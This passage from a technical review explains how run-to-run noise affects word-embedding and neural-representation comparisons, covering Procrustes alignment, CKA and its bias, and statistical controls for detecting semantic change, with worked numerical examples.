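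Rotations have also done better in practice. Maystre and colleagues trained a version of a film recommender on each of four successive six-month windows of ratings, then used film vectors from the later versions to search for similar films in the first. The search failed without alignment, and a rotation worked better than a general linear map. They also tested text retrieval with documents encoded by one model and queries by another. Rotation again did better overall, especially when the query model was the stronger one, probably because it preserved that model's geometry. A linear map could help when the query model was weaker.

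A linear map may still be the right choice if the aim is only to predict one run's vectors from another's. It tests whether the two runs contain the same linearly readable information, but not whether the distances between vectors are the same.

### Judging the fit on other items

Even a rotation can fit noise. In 300 dimensions, ten random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. A rotation can map any set of perpendicular directions onto any other set of the same size, so it can make two unrelated sets of ten random vectors seem to agree almost perfectly.

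Fitting an alignment can make even unrelated spaces look similar, especially when there are few items relative to dimensions. If two spaces consist of unrelated random vectors and there are many more items (n) than dimensions (d), the average cosine after fitting is about 0.85 × √(d/n). In 300 dimensions, that gives 0.27 for 3,000 words and 0.08 for 30,000. The formula doesn't apply to 300 words or fewer, but the average is about 0.75 for 300 words and 0.99 for ten. For words left out of the fit, the average would be zero in every case.

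Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues describe this as overfitting the rotation, which makes two spaces look closer than they are (*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, 2023). They proved that halving the error can require four times as many items. Doubling the number of dimensions may require two to four times as many items to keep the error the same. In the text-retrieval experiments of Maystre and colleagues, the gains levelled off at roughly 10,000 documents.

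The remedy is to fit the rotation Q on some of the items and measure agreement on the rest. Q is chosen to make the fitted items agree, so agreement on held-out items is better evidence that the two spaces match. The split must also account for similarity between items. If "walk" is in the fitting set and "walked" is in the test set, the test is easier than it looks, because the two words have similar vectors.

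### A test with three image classifiers

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, used held-out alignment to test whether single coordinates of a neural network are reliable. They trained ResNet-18 with three seeds on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For each test image, they recorded the 512 numbers that each network produced just before its output layer. They then correlated each coordinate's values under one seed with its values under another, and averaged the correlations over all coordinates and pairs of seeds. This average estimates the reliability of a coordinate from a single run.

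The rotation was fitted on a random half of the test images, and agreement was measured on the other half. Most of the study was repeated on CIFAR-10.

| Agreement between seeds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates, before alignment | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Single coordinates, after alignment | 0.813 | 0.902 |
| Distances between pairs of images | 0.823 | Not measured |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA), defined below | 0.852 | 0.924 |

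The rows after the first show that the three networks learned similar representations in different coordinates, although the first row alone would suggest that they had learned unrelated things. The agreement is only partial, since a reliability of 0.813 means that about 19 per cent of the variance in an aligned coordinate differs from run to run.

The value of 0.003 doesn't prove that single coordinates are meaningless. Correlating coordinate 17 with coordinate 17 would give a value near zero even if every unit in one network had an exact match at a different position in the other. But reordering probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the earlier comparison by Nelson and colleagues, the best reordering of ResNet-18's coordinates left almost twice as much error as the best rotation.

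Li and Ni also rescaled every coordinate to the same variance before fitting, which stretches individual axes, so the value of 0.813 doesn't show how well a pure rotation aligns the original features. The CKA values are more direct evidence that the original geometry is similar, because Li and Ni calculated them without this rescaling.

The CIFAR-100 result barely changed with the choice of reference seed (0.812 to 0.814) or with the share of images used for the fit (0.807 to 0.817 for shares from 25 to 75 per cent). But both checks reused the same three networks, which form only three pairs. Li and Ni did not test other architectures, so the figures may not carry over to language models or word embeddings.

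### Which words to align on

The words used for fitting are called anchors or landmarks. Each is normally matched with itself in the other space, on the assumption that it means the same in both. If it doesn't, the fit skews the rotation to bring that word's two vectors closer together.

Suppose the example above also includes "stream", at (3, 4) in the first run. The quarter turn would put it at (−4, 3), but the second run has it at (−5, 0). If all four words are anchors, Procrustes gives a rotation of 99 degrees instead of 90, because this lowers the total squared error from 10 to 7.65. The cosine between the two vectors for "stream" is then 0.88 instead of 0.80, so the word seems to have moved less than it did. The other three words, which have not moved relative to one another, each have a cosine of 0.99 with their counterparts instead of 1.

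One bad anchor among thousands hardly affects an alignment, but many can. Gruppi, Adalı and Chen (2020), in *SChME at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, tested this in a competition to detect which words had changed meaning between two periods. They aligned word2vec spaces on the most frequent shared words, starting with 300 and increasing to the whole shared vocabulary. In German and Swedish, using more anchors helped classify words more accurately as changed or unchanged. In English and Latin, accuracy peaked before the full vocabulary was reached and then fell. Gruppi and colleagues suggest that English and Latin had changed more, so their full vocabularies included more bad anchors.

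This explanation is plausible but not well tested. Each language had fewer than 50 test words, so a single word could change the accuracy by more than two percentage points. When the task was to rank words by how much they had changed, the Swedish results got worse with more anchors, which doesn't fit the explanation. Adding anchors in order of frequency also means adding rarer words, whose vectors tend to be noisier, so the decline in English and Latin may have had more than one cause.

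*Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons* (Yehezkel Lubin, Goldberger and Goldberg, 2019) uses the data to choose which pairs of vectors serve as anchors. The method assumes that each pair is either good, meaning the second vector is the rotated first vector plus a little noise, or bad, meaning the second vector is unrelated to the first. It fits a rotation to all pairs, identifies those that are more likely bad than good, refits without them, and repeats the last two steps until the share of good pairs settles. In simulations with 5,000 GloVe vectors, bad pairs harmed ordinary Procrustes and harmed a general linear map even more, but the new method recovered the correct rotation.

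The method rejected 45.5 per cent of the pairs when applied to English vectors from the 1900s and 1990s. With ordinary Procrustes, the 1900s word nearest to the modern "car" was "cab", and the one nearest to "driver" was "stepped". The new method matched each word to itself. Only 121 rejected words remained after the team removed infrequent ones, so the number of rejections is not a count of words that changed meaning. "Gay" also matched itself, even though its meaning has changed, because the 1900s data had no usable vectors for words such as "homosexual".

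Dropping the anchor pairs that fit badly makes the rest look good, so the fit on the remaining pairs is a poor measure of how similar the spaces are. A fairer test is to set aside some words before the procedure starts and include all of them in the final score.

Two runs on the same text are easier to align than texts from different periods, because no word has changed its meaning. The main concern is that rare words have noisy vectors. It makes sense to fit the alignment on frequent words but test it on rare ones too, since otherwise the result will describe only the most stable part of the vocabulary. The choice of words matters more in historical comparisons, where an alignment error can look like a change of meaning.

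### Comparing spaces without a fitted map

Two spaces can also be compared without moving either. One way is to calculate the distance between every pair of items in each run and then correlate the two sets of distances. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. Li and Ni used it on a random sample of pairs to obtain the value of 0.823.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of dot products instead. First subtract from each coordinate its average over the items. Let K be the table of dot products between items in the first run, and L the same table for the second. Then

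CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums cover all entries. This is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 if the spaces differ only by a rotation, a reflection, a shift or uniform scaling, and it generally falls if single axes are stretched. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks, also describe versions that replace the dot product with other measures of similarity, but these gave similar results in most of their experiments.

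A high CKA doesn't guarantee stable neighbours. In the four-word example, the CKA between the two spaces is 0.85 even though "river" gets a new nearest neighbour. The correlation between the two spaces' distances is only 0.66, so scores from the two methods aren't interchangeable.

CKA and Procrustes can also disagree, because they use the singular values of BAᵀ differently. After centring, the numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares, whereas Procrustes uses their sum. CKA therefore depends more on the few strongest directions and may miss differences in weaker ones. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* reports a case where this may matter.

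This 2021 paper compared copies of BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds. The copies had about the same accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy on unfamiliar data. Procrustes distance tracked these differences better than CKA did.

Chance agreement affects CKA too. For unrelated random vectors representing n words in d dimensions, CKA averages about d/(n + d). In 300 dimensions, that is 0.50 for 300 words and 0.09 for 3,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses random matrices to demonstrate the problem and shows that a debiased version of CKA finds no similarity between them. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) describes an error in the opposite direction. If researchers record only a few of a network's units, CKA is too low on average,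 even with an estimator that corrects for the limited number of inputs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recommend checking any of these scores by shuffling the items of one space, so that "river" might be paired with "invoice", and recalculating the score, at least 200 times. The real score is meaningful only if it clearly exceeds the scores from the shuffled pairings. In their simulations, the chance level of CKA rose with the number of dimensions, while that of correlated distances stayed near zero.

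Chance probably contributed little to Li and Ni's CKA of 0.852, because the formula gives a chance level of only 0.09 for their 5,000 held-out images and 512 dimensions. Chance also matters little in comparisons of several runs of one model on the same items, since every pair has a similar chance level. It matters more for claims that wide networks agree better across seeds than narrow ones.

Corrections reduce the bias of CKA but cannot remove it. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. It proposes using the squared distance between the two centred tables of dot products, which has an unbiased estimator.

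### Is the difference only a rotation?

Some researchers attribute the disagreement between runs to a difference in coordinates. Hamilton and colleagues write that SVD and SGNS "may result in arbitrary orthogonal transformations", which leave the cosines within each space unchanged. *Dialectograms* (2023) similarly suggests that two GloVe runs on the same text might produce different numbers but the same distances between all words.

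Kornblith and colleagues point out that if the random starting weights favour no direction, training is equally likely to follow any rotated version of the same path. This is a good reason to expect two runs to differ by a rotation, but it doesn't show that they differ in no other way.

The neighbour lists show that the runs differ by more than a rotation. A rotation alone would leave every word with the same neighbours in the same order, which did not happen in any of the tests described earlier.

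These changes are compatible with the weaker claim that rotation accounts for most of the difference between runs. Suppose word vectors in 300 dimensions were as reliable after alignment as Li and Ni's image features, with 81 per cent of the variance shared and the rest independent noise spread evenly over all directions. The noise in the cosine between two words would then have a standard deviation of only about 0.03, but that is more than the 0.02 assumed in the earlier calculation of how often close candidates swap places. Two spaces can therefore match closely after rotation and still disagree about which word is nearest, and alignment cannot remove that disagreement.

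## Telling a change of meaning from a change of run

Researchers who study how words change meaning usually train one vector space for each period, rotate the spaces into alignment, and measure the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a word's old and new vectors. They interpret a large distance as a large change of meaning. But the spaces come from separate runs on different texts, so a word's vector moves even if its meaning stays the same.

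Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, worked out how far an unchanged word should move. Suppose x and y are two vectors of length 1 for the same word, in the same coordinates, from independent samples of the same language. Then ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2x · y, which is twice the cosine distance. On average, ‖x − y‖² is also twice the sum of the variances of the coordinates, so

expected cosine distance = Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) + …

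If each of 300 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.02, the expected distance is 300 × 0.0004, or 0.12. A distance of 0.12 between a word's vectors for the 1900s and the 1990s would then be no evidence that its meaning had changed.

### The case for the method

Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues (2014), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change*, applied the method to a century of books, a decade of Amazon film reviews and several years of Twitter posts. They aligned each word using a linear map fitted on its nearest neighbours, then measured how far it had moved from its starting position in each period. In October 2012, when Hurricane Sandy struck the American coast, searches for both "hurricane" and "Sandy" rose sharply, but only the vector for "Sandy" shifted. In books, "tape" began to move in the 1950s, when tape recorders were spreading.

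One test of whether a shift is significant compares a word's average distance after a given date with its average before it, then shuffles the order of the periods many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled series with a larger jump at that date. This gives some protection against run noise, because one odd run affects one point and rarely looks like a lasting jump. But the test needs a long series, so it can't be used with only two periods. It also assumes that the random errors are about equally large in every period. A word that becomes rarer gets noisier vectors, so its distance can rise and stay high without any change of meaning.

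Hamilton and colleagues tested the method on texts in English, French, German and Chinese. They first checked 28 known shifts, such as "gay" moving toward "homosexual" and away from "happy". In their largest English corpus, SGNS got the direction of all 28 shifts right, and 89 per cent of the shifts were statistically significant. This test uses only cosines within each decade, so it is evidence for the vectors but not for the measured distance between a word's old and new positions.

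They tested that distance by listing the ten English words that each method found had moved most between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged that seven of the ten words from SGNS had really changed meaning, compared with four from SVD and one from PPMI. One of these was "headed", which had shifted from describing the top of something to describing a direction of travel. Some of the words that hadn't really changed, such as "special" and "cover", made the lists because of advertisements printed in the books.

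### Two proposed laws

Hamilton and colleagues then used SGNS to look for regularities across whole vocabularies. They proposed a law of conformity, that frequent words change more slowly, and a law of innovation, that words with more senses change faster than equally frequent words with fewer senses. In symbols,

Δ ∝ fᵃ × sᵇ

Here Δ is the distance a word moves from one decade to the next, f is its frequency, and s is a measure of how many senses it has. They estimated s from the words that occur near the target word. "Mail" and "letter" both occur near "postage" and also near each other, which suggests that "postage" has a single sense. Depending on the corpus, a ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 and b from 0.08 to 0.53. (Before fitting, they rescaled the logarithms of the distances to a standard deviation of 1, so these exponents don't apply directly to raw distances.)

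Noise matters more for such laws than for a list of ten extreme cases, since most words hardly change in a decade. Rare words also have noisier vectors, so noise alone could produce the law of conformity. Hamilton and colleagues recognised this problem in SVD but argued that SGNS avoids it, because they started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors. This removes differences caused by random starting values, but each decade still has its own sample of text. Hamilton and colleagues also note that starting from earlier vectors may introduce the opposite bias, because frequent words receive more updates and can move further from where they started. That bias would work against the law of conformity, so it can't explain their result.

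### Texts in which nothing changed

Dubossarsky and colleagues tested the laws on texts in which no word could have changed its meaning. They took 10 million five-word sequences of English fiction for each year from 1900 to 1999 and grouped them by decade. For one control, they shuffled the sequences between decades so that every decade contained the same mixture. For another, they drew 30 samples of 10 million sequences from the fiction of 1999 alone, so any distance between these samples must be noise.

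In the shuffled texts, words still appeared to change from decade to decade, but less than in the genuine ones. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the genuine texts and −0.747 in the shuffled ones.

In the samples from 1999, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.915 for raw co-occurrence counts, only −0.295 for PPMI, and −0.793 after SVD compressed the PPMI table. Compression distorts the vectors of rare words more than those of frequent ones, which brings the false correlation back.

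The team also fitted regressions to measure how much of the variance in apparent change each law explained. One of these laws, which Dubossarsky and other colleagues had proposed in 2015, holds that words for prototypical members of a category, such as "robin" among birds, change less in meaning.

| Predictors of change | SVD, genuine texts | SVD, shuffled texts | PPMI, genuine texts | PPMI, shuffled texts |
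|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% | 8% | 0% |
| Frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% | 9% | 4% |
| Frequency and prototypicality | 65% | 60% | 2% | 0% |

With SVD, frequency explained only 11 percentage points more of the variance in the genuine texts than in the shuffled ones. The gap was 8 points for frequency and number of senses together, and 5 for frequency and prototypicality. These gaps are a rough guide to what remains of the laws, since subtracting percentages doesn't strictly separate real change from noise.

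The evidence was weakest for the law of innovation. Adding the number of senses to frequency raised the explained variance in the genuine texts by only one point. With SVD, the estimated effect of senses was almost the same in genuine texts (0.43) as in shuffled ones (0.40). With PPMI, it was 0.49 in genuine texts and −0.52 in shuffled ones, which could indicate a real effect. But frequency and number of senses are closely related, so a regression can't separate their effects reliably.

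The controls show that the correlation Hamilton and colleagues relied on would appear even if no word had changed meaning, but they do not refute the law of conformity. A large real change unrelated to frequency should have weakened the correlation in the genuine texts. It did not, so the real change was either small compared with the noise or also lower for frequent words. Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that frequency probably has a real but small effect.

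Their regressions used SVD and PPMI, while the laws were derived from SGNS. They report that SGNS and SVD gave similar results on the samples from 1999, but this is a less direct test of Hamilton and colleagues' version, in which training for each decade started from the previous decade's vectors.

### Keeping all periods in one space

Another approach avoids training separate spaces. *Time-Out* (Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues, 2019) tested Temporal Referencing, which trains a single model on the texts of all periods together. Before training, the program marks each target word with its decade when it is the word in focus, so "computer" becomes "computer_1920" in texts from the 1920s. The word stays unmarked when it is a neighbour of another word. Each target word therefore gets one vector per decade, and all decades share the same context vectors.

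The shared context vectors make alignment unnecessary, because any linear map that the training objective permits applies equally to every decade. A new run can still change the cosine between "computer_1920" and "computer_1960". The method also relies on most context words keeping their meaning.

The team trained both versions on American texts from the 1920s to the 1970s and on a shuffled copy, then subtracted the average distance in the shuffled texts from the average in the real ones. They also built an artificial test from modern texts, which they divided at random into seven "periods". To simulate a new sense for each of 356 words, they gradually added sentences in which the word replaced a different one. They made another 356 words more frequent by the same amount without giving them a new sense. The team classified a word as changed if the largest of its six distances between successive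 periods fell at one of the four steps where they added new sentences.

| Measure | SGNS, separate spaces | SGNS, shared space | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine minus shuffled distance | 0.033 | 0.059 | 0 |
| Unchanged words classified correctly | 37% | 57% | 33% |
| Words with an unrelated new sense classified correctly | 86% | 91% | 67% |
| Words with a related new sense classified correctly | 78% | 78% | 67% |

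The aligned spaces did little better than chance at identifying unchanged words. They misclassified noise as a change of meaning in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for Temporal Referencing.

*Time-Out* attributes much of the improvement to avoiding alignment. A shared space raised the difference between genuine and shuffled texts by only 0.005 for PPMI, which needs no rotation, compared with 0.026 for SGNS. This suggests that avoiding alignment helps, but SGNS may also benefit more than PPMI because it has to learn its context vectors, and a shared space trains them on all decades at once.

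Temporal Referencing doesn't remove the noise completely. Among real words, the average distance was 0.31 for the 13 whose meaning had changed and 0.21 for the 19 whose meaning had not. Interpreting a distance of 0.21 for a new word would still require a control.

### Comparing neighbour lists instead

In *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021) train a separate space for each set of texts and don't align the spaces. They list a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours in each space and count how many appear in both lists. The fewer neighbours the lists share, the more the word's use is likely to differ between the sets of texts.

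They compared tweets by younger and older celebrities, among other groups. For the older group, the neighbours of "dam" included "basin", "river" and "reservoir". For the younger group, they included "damm", "huh" and "ahh", which suggests that they used the word as an exclamation. A researcher can see from the lists why the method picked out "dam", which a distance between aligned vectors doesn't show. The aligned method also tended to select people's names.

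To measure stability, Gonen and colleagues trained the embeddings twice with different seeds and compared the words at the top of the two rankings. Neighbour lists gave more consistent rankings than aligned distances in every comparison, whether of the top 10 words or the top 1,000. Short neighbour lists are often unstable, but with 1,000 neighbours many small errors average out.

Greater stability did not always mean greater accuracy. On 21 German words whose use differs between subject areas, neighbour lists agreed better with human judgements than aligned distances did (rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.80). On 19 German words that had changed over time, neighbour lists agreed less well (0.59 and 0.81). This difference is uncertain too, because with 19 words a correlation of 0.59 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) raises the same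 problem with SemEval-2020 Task 1, where small differences between methods may be sampling noise.

Gonen and colleagues present their results as candidates for a person to check, not as proof that a word has changed. A stable ranking can still be wrong if the two sets of texts differ in subject or genre.

### Averaging 80 runs

In *Subdiffusive Semantic Evolution in Indo-European Languages*, Asztalos, Palla and Czégel (2022) trained SGNS 80 times for each ten-year window of Google Books. To reduce training noise, they aligned the 80 spaces and averaged each word's vectors. They then aligned the averages across time. Every window contained the same number of co-occurrences, so the growing number of books could not make later vectors less noisy.

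They used these averages to study how far words drift. In a random walk, the average squared distance from the start grows in proportion to time, t. For words in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, this distance grew roughly as t to the power of 0.4 to 0.5, so they drifted from their starting points much more slowly than they would in a random walk.

Noise could produce a similar result, which is one reason averaging matters here. Suppose words follow a random walk that adds 1 unit of squared distance per decade, and noise adds a constant 4 units. Between the first decade and the tenth, the measured squared distance grows from 5 to 14. It appears to grow as t to the power of 0.45, although the true power is 1.

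Averaging over 80 runs removes almost all the noise from training, but not the noise from which books the corpus contains. Asztalos and colleagues compared their results with randomised paths, which behaved much more like random walks. But noise that pushes a word away in one period usually disappears in the next, so the word seems to move back, and randomising the paths would remove this effect too. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the results, because in the example the apparent power would rise over time, whereas the measured averages closely followed a single power. Shuffling the texts would have been a more direct test.

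### Testing single words

The controls described so far can show that a pattern across thousands of words is false, but a historian often wants to know whether one word has changed meaning. Bochkarev, Maslennikova and Shevlyakova (2024) developed a test for this in *Testing of Statistical Significance of Semantic Changes Detected by Diachronic Word Embedding*. They pooled American texts from the 1990s and 2000s, drew 100 random samples, each containing half the texts, and trained a model on each sample. They also trained 100 models on a single sample, changing only the random numbers.

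Two models agreed on a word's nearest neighbour 78.6 per cent of the time when trained on identical texts, but only 60.9 per cent of the time when trained on different samples. Retraining on the same texts therefore reveals only part of the noise in a historical comparison. Noise was also greater for rare words, though it fell more slowly with frequency than the usual square-root rule implies. For words 256 times as frequent, the typical noise in cosines was about a third as large from retraining and about a quarter as large from the choice of texts, compared with the sixteenth expected under that rule.

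Their significance test counts the neighbours a word shares between the two decades. The p-value is the proportion of pairs of random samples with that many shared neighbours or fewer. At the 5 per cent level, the nearest neighbour had changed significantly for 0.37 per cent of words. Such a test can flag up to 5 per cent of unchanged words, so this figure alone doesn't show that any word had changed.

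For lists of up to 1,000 neighbours, by contrast, as many as 89.8 per cent of words showed a significant change. Bochkarev and colleagues conclude that large lists are unsuitable for detecting changes of meaning, which conflicts with the advice of Gonen and colleagues. The two results may be compatible. If long lists contain little noise, even a trivial difference between two decades of text becomes significant, but ranking words by the size of the difference can still be useful.

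The test may also exaggerate significance. Two random halves drawn independently from the same collection share about half their texts, whereas the 1990s and the 2000s share none. The random samples therefore resemble each other more than two separate samples of an unchanging language would. For a simple average, this overlap halves the variance of the difference between samples. Randomly splitting the texts into two non-overlapping halves would avoid the problem.

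Even a significant difference in use may not be a change of meaning. Bochkarev and colleagues examined eight words whose nearest neighbours had changed significantly, and judged that at most two had gained a new meaning. The neighbours of "Katrina" changed from women's names to words about the hurricane. The nearest neighbour of "Windows" changed from "PCs" to "XP" because Microsoft had released a new version of the same product.

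### Contextual models

Researchers now often use a single contextual model for all periods instead of retraining for each one. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) describes and uses the standard procedure, which is to produce a vector for every occurrence of a word in both periods with one model, then compare the two sets of vectors. The two sets share a coordinate system, so they need no alignment, and differences between runs can't add to the distance between them.

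Having many vectors per word also makes it easier to test for sampling noise. In *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, Liu, Medlar and Glowacka use a permutation test, which repeatedly assigns a word's occurrences to the two periods at random and recalculates the distance. They also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the words flagged as changed. In simulations, this suppressed false positives and so gave high precision.

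*SynFlow* (2026), a toolkit that compares how often a word occurs in different kinds of context, offers similar tests. It can also shrink distances based on few observations. If the smaller period has c observations, below a threshold k set by the user, the distance is multiplied by c/k. With 20 observations and a threshold of 50, a distance of 0.40 becomes 0.16. This reduces false alarms, but it also makes rare words seem to change less, so it could create a false link between frequency and change that runs opposite to the law of conformity.

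Random controls work for language models too. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) looks for a direction that separates early items from late ones. As a control, it labels randomly chosen items "early" or "late" regardless of their dates. If the original direction represents time, the direction found from the random labels should have almost no correlation with the dates.

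A study that uses one model for all periods still depends on a single training run, and a model trained from another seed might rank the same words differently. As with WEAT, a permutation test can't detect this. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* compares several models, which is a useful check, but the models differ in more than their seeds.

Researchers still train separate spaces where texts are scarce. Jayatilleke and de Silva (2026), in *Dynamics of Meaning*, studied Sinhala from the 13th to the 20th century, using a dated corpus of only about 65,000 words. They trained a 50-dimensional word2vec space for each of six centuries and aligned the spaces on 210 shared words. By the earlier formula for chance agreement, 210 pairs of unrelated vectors in 50 dimensions would have an average cosine of about 0.4 after alignment, so a moderate similarity between centuries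 could come from the alignment alone. They also used a single fine-tuned Llama model for all the centuries, partly to avoid training on such small samples.

### A worked comparison

A researcher with static embeddings can estimate the noise for each word by comparing runs within a period. One way is to split each period's documents at random into five equal parts, train a model on each part, and align the ten runs to one space. Each word then has 10 distances between runs within the early period, 10 within the late period and 25 between the periods.

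Let E and L be a word's average distances within the early and late periods, and B its average distance between them. The part of B that noise doesn't explain is

excess = B − (E + L)/2

For vectors of length 1, the expected excess is half the squared distance between the word's true average positions in the two periods, so it is zero if the word has not moved, however noisy its vectors are. In the invented example below, the early period is the 1900s and the late period is the 1990s.

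| Word | Within the 1900s (E) | Within the 1990s (L) | Between the periods (B) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Broadcast" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| "Lassitude" | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| "Record" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The evidence for a change of meaning is stronger for "record" than for "lassitude", even though the distance between periods is about half as large. "Record" is a common word whose vectors vary little between runs, and its distance is three times what noise would produce. The distance for "lassitude" is no larger between periods than between two runs within the 1990s, so there is little sign that its meaning has changed.

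To test whether an excess could have arisen by chance, the researcher can regroup the ten runs. There are 126 ways to divide them into two groups of five, so if the real division gives the largest excess, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. That may be enough for one word chosen in advance. But in a search through 10,000 unchanged words, about 80 would reach this p-value by chance.

Dividing each period into ten parts would allow 92,378 groupings, but each run would then have only a tenth of the period's text, and its vectors would be noisier. The researcher can instead train one model on each whole period, then pool all the documents, divide them at random into two collections of the original sizes, and train a new pair of models. Repeating the random division and training 999 times allows p-values as low as 0.001 without reducing the text per run, but it takes 1,998 extra runs.

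## Averaging over runs and estimating uncertainty

A single training run gives one value for each cosine or bias score. Averaging over many runs usually gives a steadier value, and the spread across runs shows how far off a single run could have been.

### Fifty models per setting

Antoniak and Mimno measured this spread on six collections of the kind historians and social scientists study. They removed duplicate documents and words that occurred fewer than 20 times.

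| Corpus | Documents | Words per document | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, sports, 2000 | 8,786 | 708 | 12,475 |
| *New York Times*, music, 2000 | 3,666 | 715 | 9,762 |
| Reddit, AskScience | 331,635 | 44 | 16,901 |
| Reddit, AskHistorians | 63,578 | 66 | 9,384 |
| US Court of Appeals, 4th Circuit | 5,368 | 2,281 | 16,639 |
| US Court of Appeals, 9th Circuit | 9,729 | 2,108 | 22,146 |

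They used SGNS, GloVe, PPMI with SVD, and latent semantic analysis (LSA), which applies SVD to a table of each word's count in each document. They trained 50 models in each of their three settings (fixed order, shuffled order and bootstrap samples) and measured how much the cosines varied.

GloVe and LSA gave the most stable cosines when the documents stayed the same, whether or not their order changed. PPMI gave the least stable cosines in every setting. Resampling the documents increased the variation for all four methods, but by less for PPMI than for the others.

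The lists for "pregnancy" in the 9th Circuit's opinions show how much can change. Antoniak and Mimno print the ten nearest neighbours from seven SGNS models, each trained on a different bootstrap sample. These are the top five from four of them:

| Run | Nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" | Apparent theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | viability, pregnancies, abortion, abortions, fetus | Abortion law |
| 4 | surgery, visit, therapy, pain, hospitalization | Medical treatment |
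| 5 | trimester, surgery, incarceration, visit, arrival | Prisons and family visits |
| 7 | abdomen, tenure, stepfather, wife, groin | Relatives and parts of the body |

On average, any two of the seven lists share 2.3 of their ten words, and no word is in all seven. Closely ranked words often swap places between runs, but here the apparent topic changes too. A researcher with only one run could have written about judges and abortion (run 1) or judges and prisons (run 5).

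The length of the opinions helps explain this. A bootstrap sample of N documents leaves out any given document with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37 per cent, and includes it at least twice with probability about 26 per cent. If "pregnancy" occurs near "incarceration" mainly in one long opinion, the association vanishes from more than a third of the samples and counts double or more in about a quarter. Antoniak and Mimno call a word "bursty" if, like a defendant's name, it is rare overall but frequent in a few documents. They found more variation with longer documents and with smaller corpora.

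Some words are more stable. In seven GloVe models of AskScience, "selection" was always the nearest neighbour of "evolution", and "natural", "evolutionary" and "convergent" were in every list of neighbours. But "human" and "humans" ranked second and third in one list and were missing from another. The two examples differ in word, corpus and method, so we can't conclude from them that GloVe is more stable than SGNS.

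Antoniak and Mimno advise researchers to "never rely on single embedding models for distance calculations". They recommend averaging over many bootstrap samples, especially for small corpora, and reporting the variability along with the mean. In every case they tested, averaging was enough to give stable results.

### Which spread to report

Bootstrap runs normally use new random numbers as well as new documents, so the spread across them includes both kinds of noise. Comparing it with the spread across runs on the fixed corpus separates the two. Suppose a cosine has a standard deviation of 0.02 over 50 runs on identical documents and 0.05 over 50 bootstrap runs. The documents then contribute a standard deviation of √(0.05² − 0.02²), or about 0.046.

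The average of the 50 bootstrap runs has a standard error of 0.05/√50, or 0.007. This measures how close the average is to the one that infinitely many bootstrap samples of the same opinions would give, so reporting it as the uncertainty of a claim about the judges would be a mistake. If the judges had written a different set of opinions, the cosine could easily have changed by 0.046. More runs reduce the standard error, but only more documents could reduce this variation.

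Even 0.046 may be too low if the documents aren't independent. When several opinions concern the same dispute, resampling individual opinions treats them as separate evidence. Resampling whole disputes would give a more realistic spread.

### Similarities, vectors or findings

Researchers can combine runs at different stages of the analysis.

| What they combine | Alignment needed? | Result | Main drawback |
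|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities or scores | No | A mean and a spread for each number | No single space for later work |
| Aligned vectors | Yes | One averaged space | Cosines rise, most for noisy words |
| Findings | No | The share of runs that support a claim | Depends on where the researcher sets the threshold |

The simplest method is to average similarities across runs. In the earlier example, the cosine of "river" with "stream" was 0.96 in one run and 0.60 in the other, while its cosine with "lake" was 0.80 in both. The averages are 0.78 and 0.80, so "lake" ranks first by 0.02. This ranking means little, because the cosine with "stream" differed by 0.36 between the two runs.

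Averaging over more runs helps to settle close rankings. With the noise level assumed earlier, two candidates whose true cosines differ by 0.01 came out in the wrong order in 36 per cent of single runs. Averaging over 8 runs would reduce this to 16 per cent, and averaging over 32 runs to about 2 per cent.

Counting how often a finding recurs suits claims that are true or false in each run, such as "'abortion' is among the ten nearest neighbours of 'pregnancy'". "Abortion", "surgery", "visit" and "tenure" each appear in four of the seven printed lists. Seven runs are too few for a precise estimate, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of runs is about 25 to 84 per cent. With 50 runs and a similar share, it would be about 42 to 69 per cent.

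All of these approaches require care when a word is missing from some bootstrap samples. If a rare word falls below the frequency threshold in a third of the samples, its average covers only the samples in which it was relatively common.

### Why vectors need alignment first

Averaging the raw vectors of two runs fails because each run has its own orientation. Suppose one run has "river" at (4, 3), "lake" at (5, 0) and "invoice" at (−3, 4), and another has the same vectors with the sign of every first coordinate reversed. Both runs give the same cosines, but the averages are (0, 3) for "river", (0, 0) for "lake" and (0, 4) for "invoice". The cosine between "river" and "invoice" is now 1 instead of 0, and "lake" has no direction.

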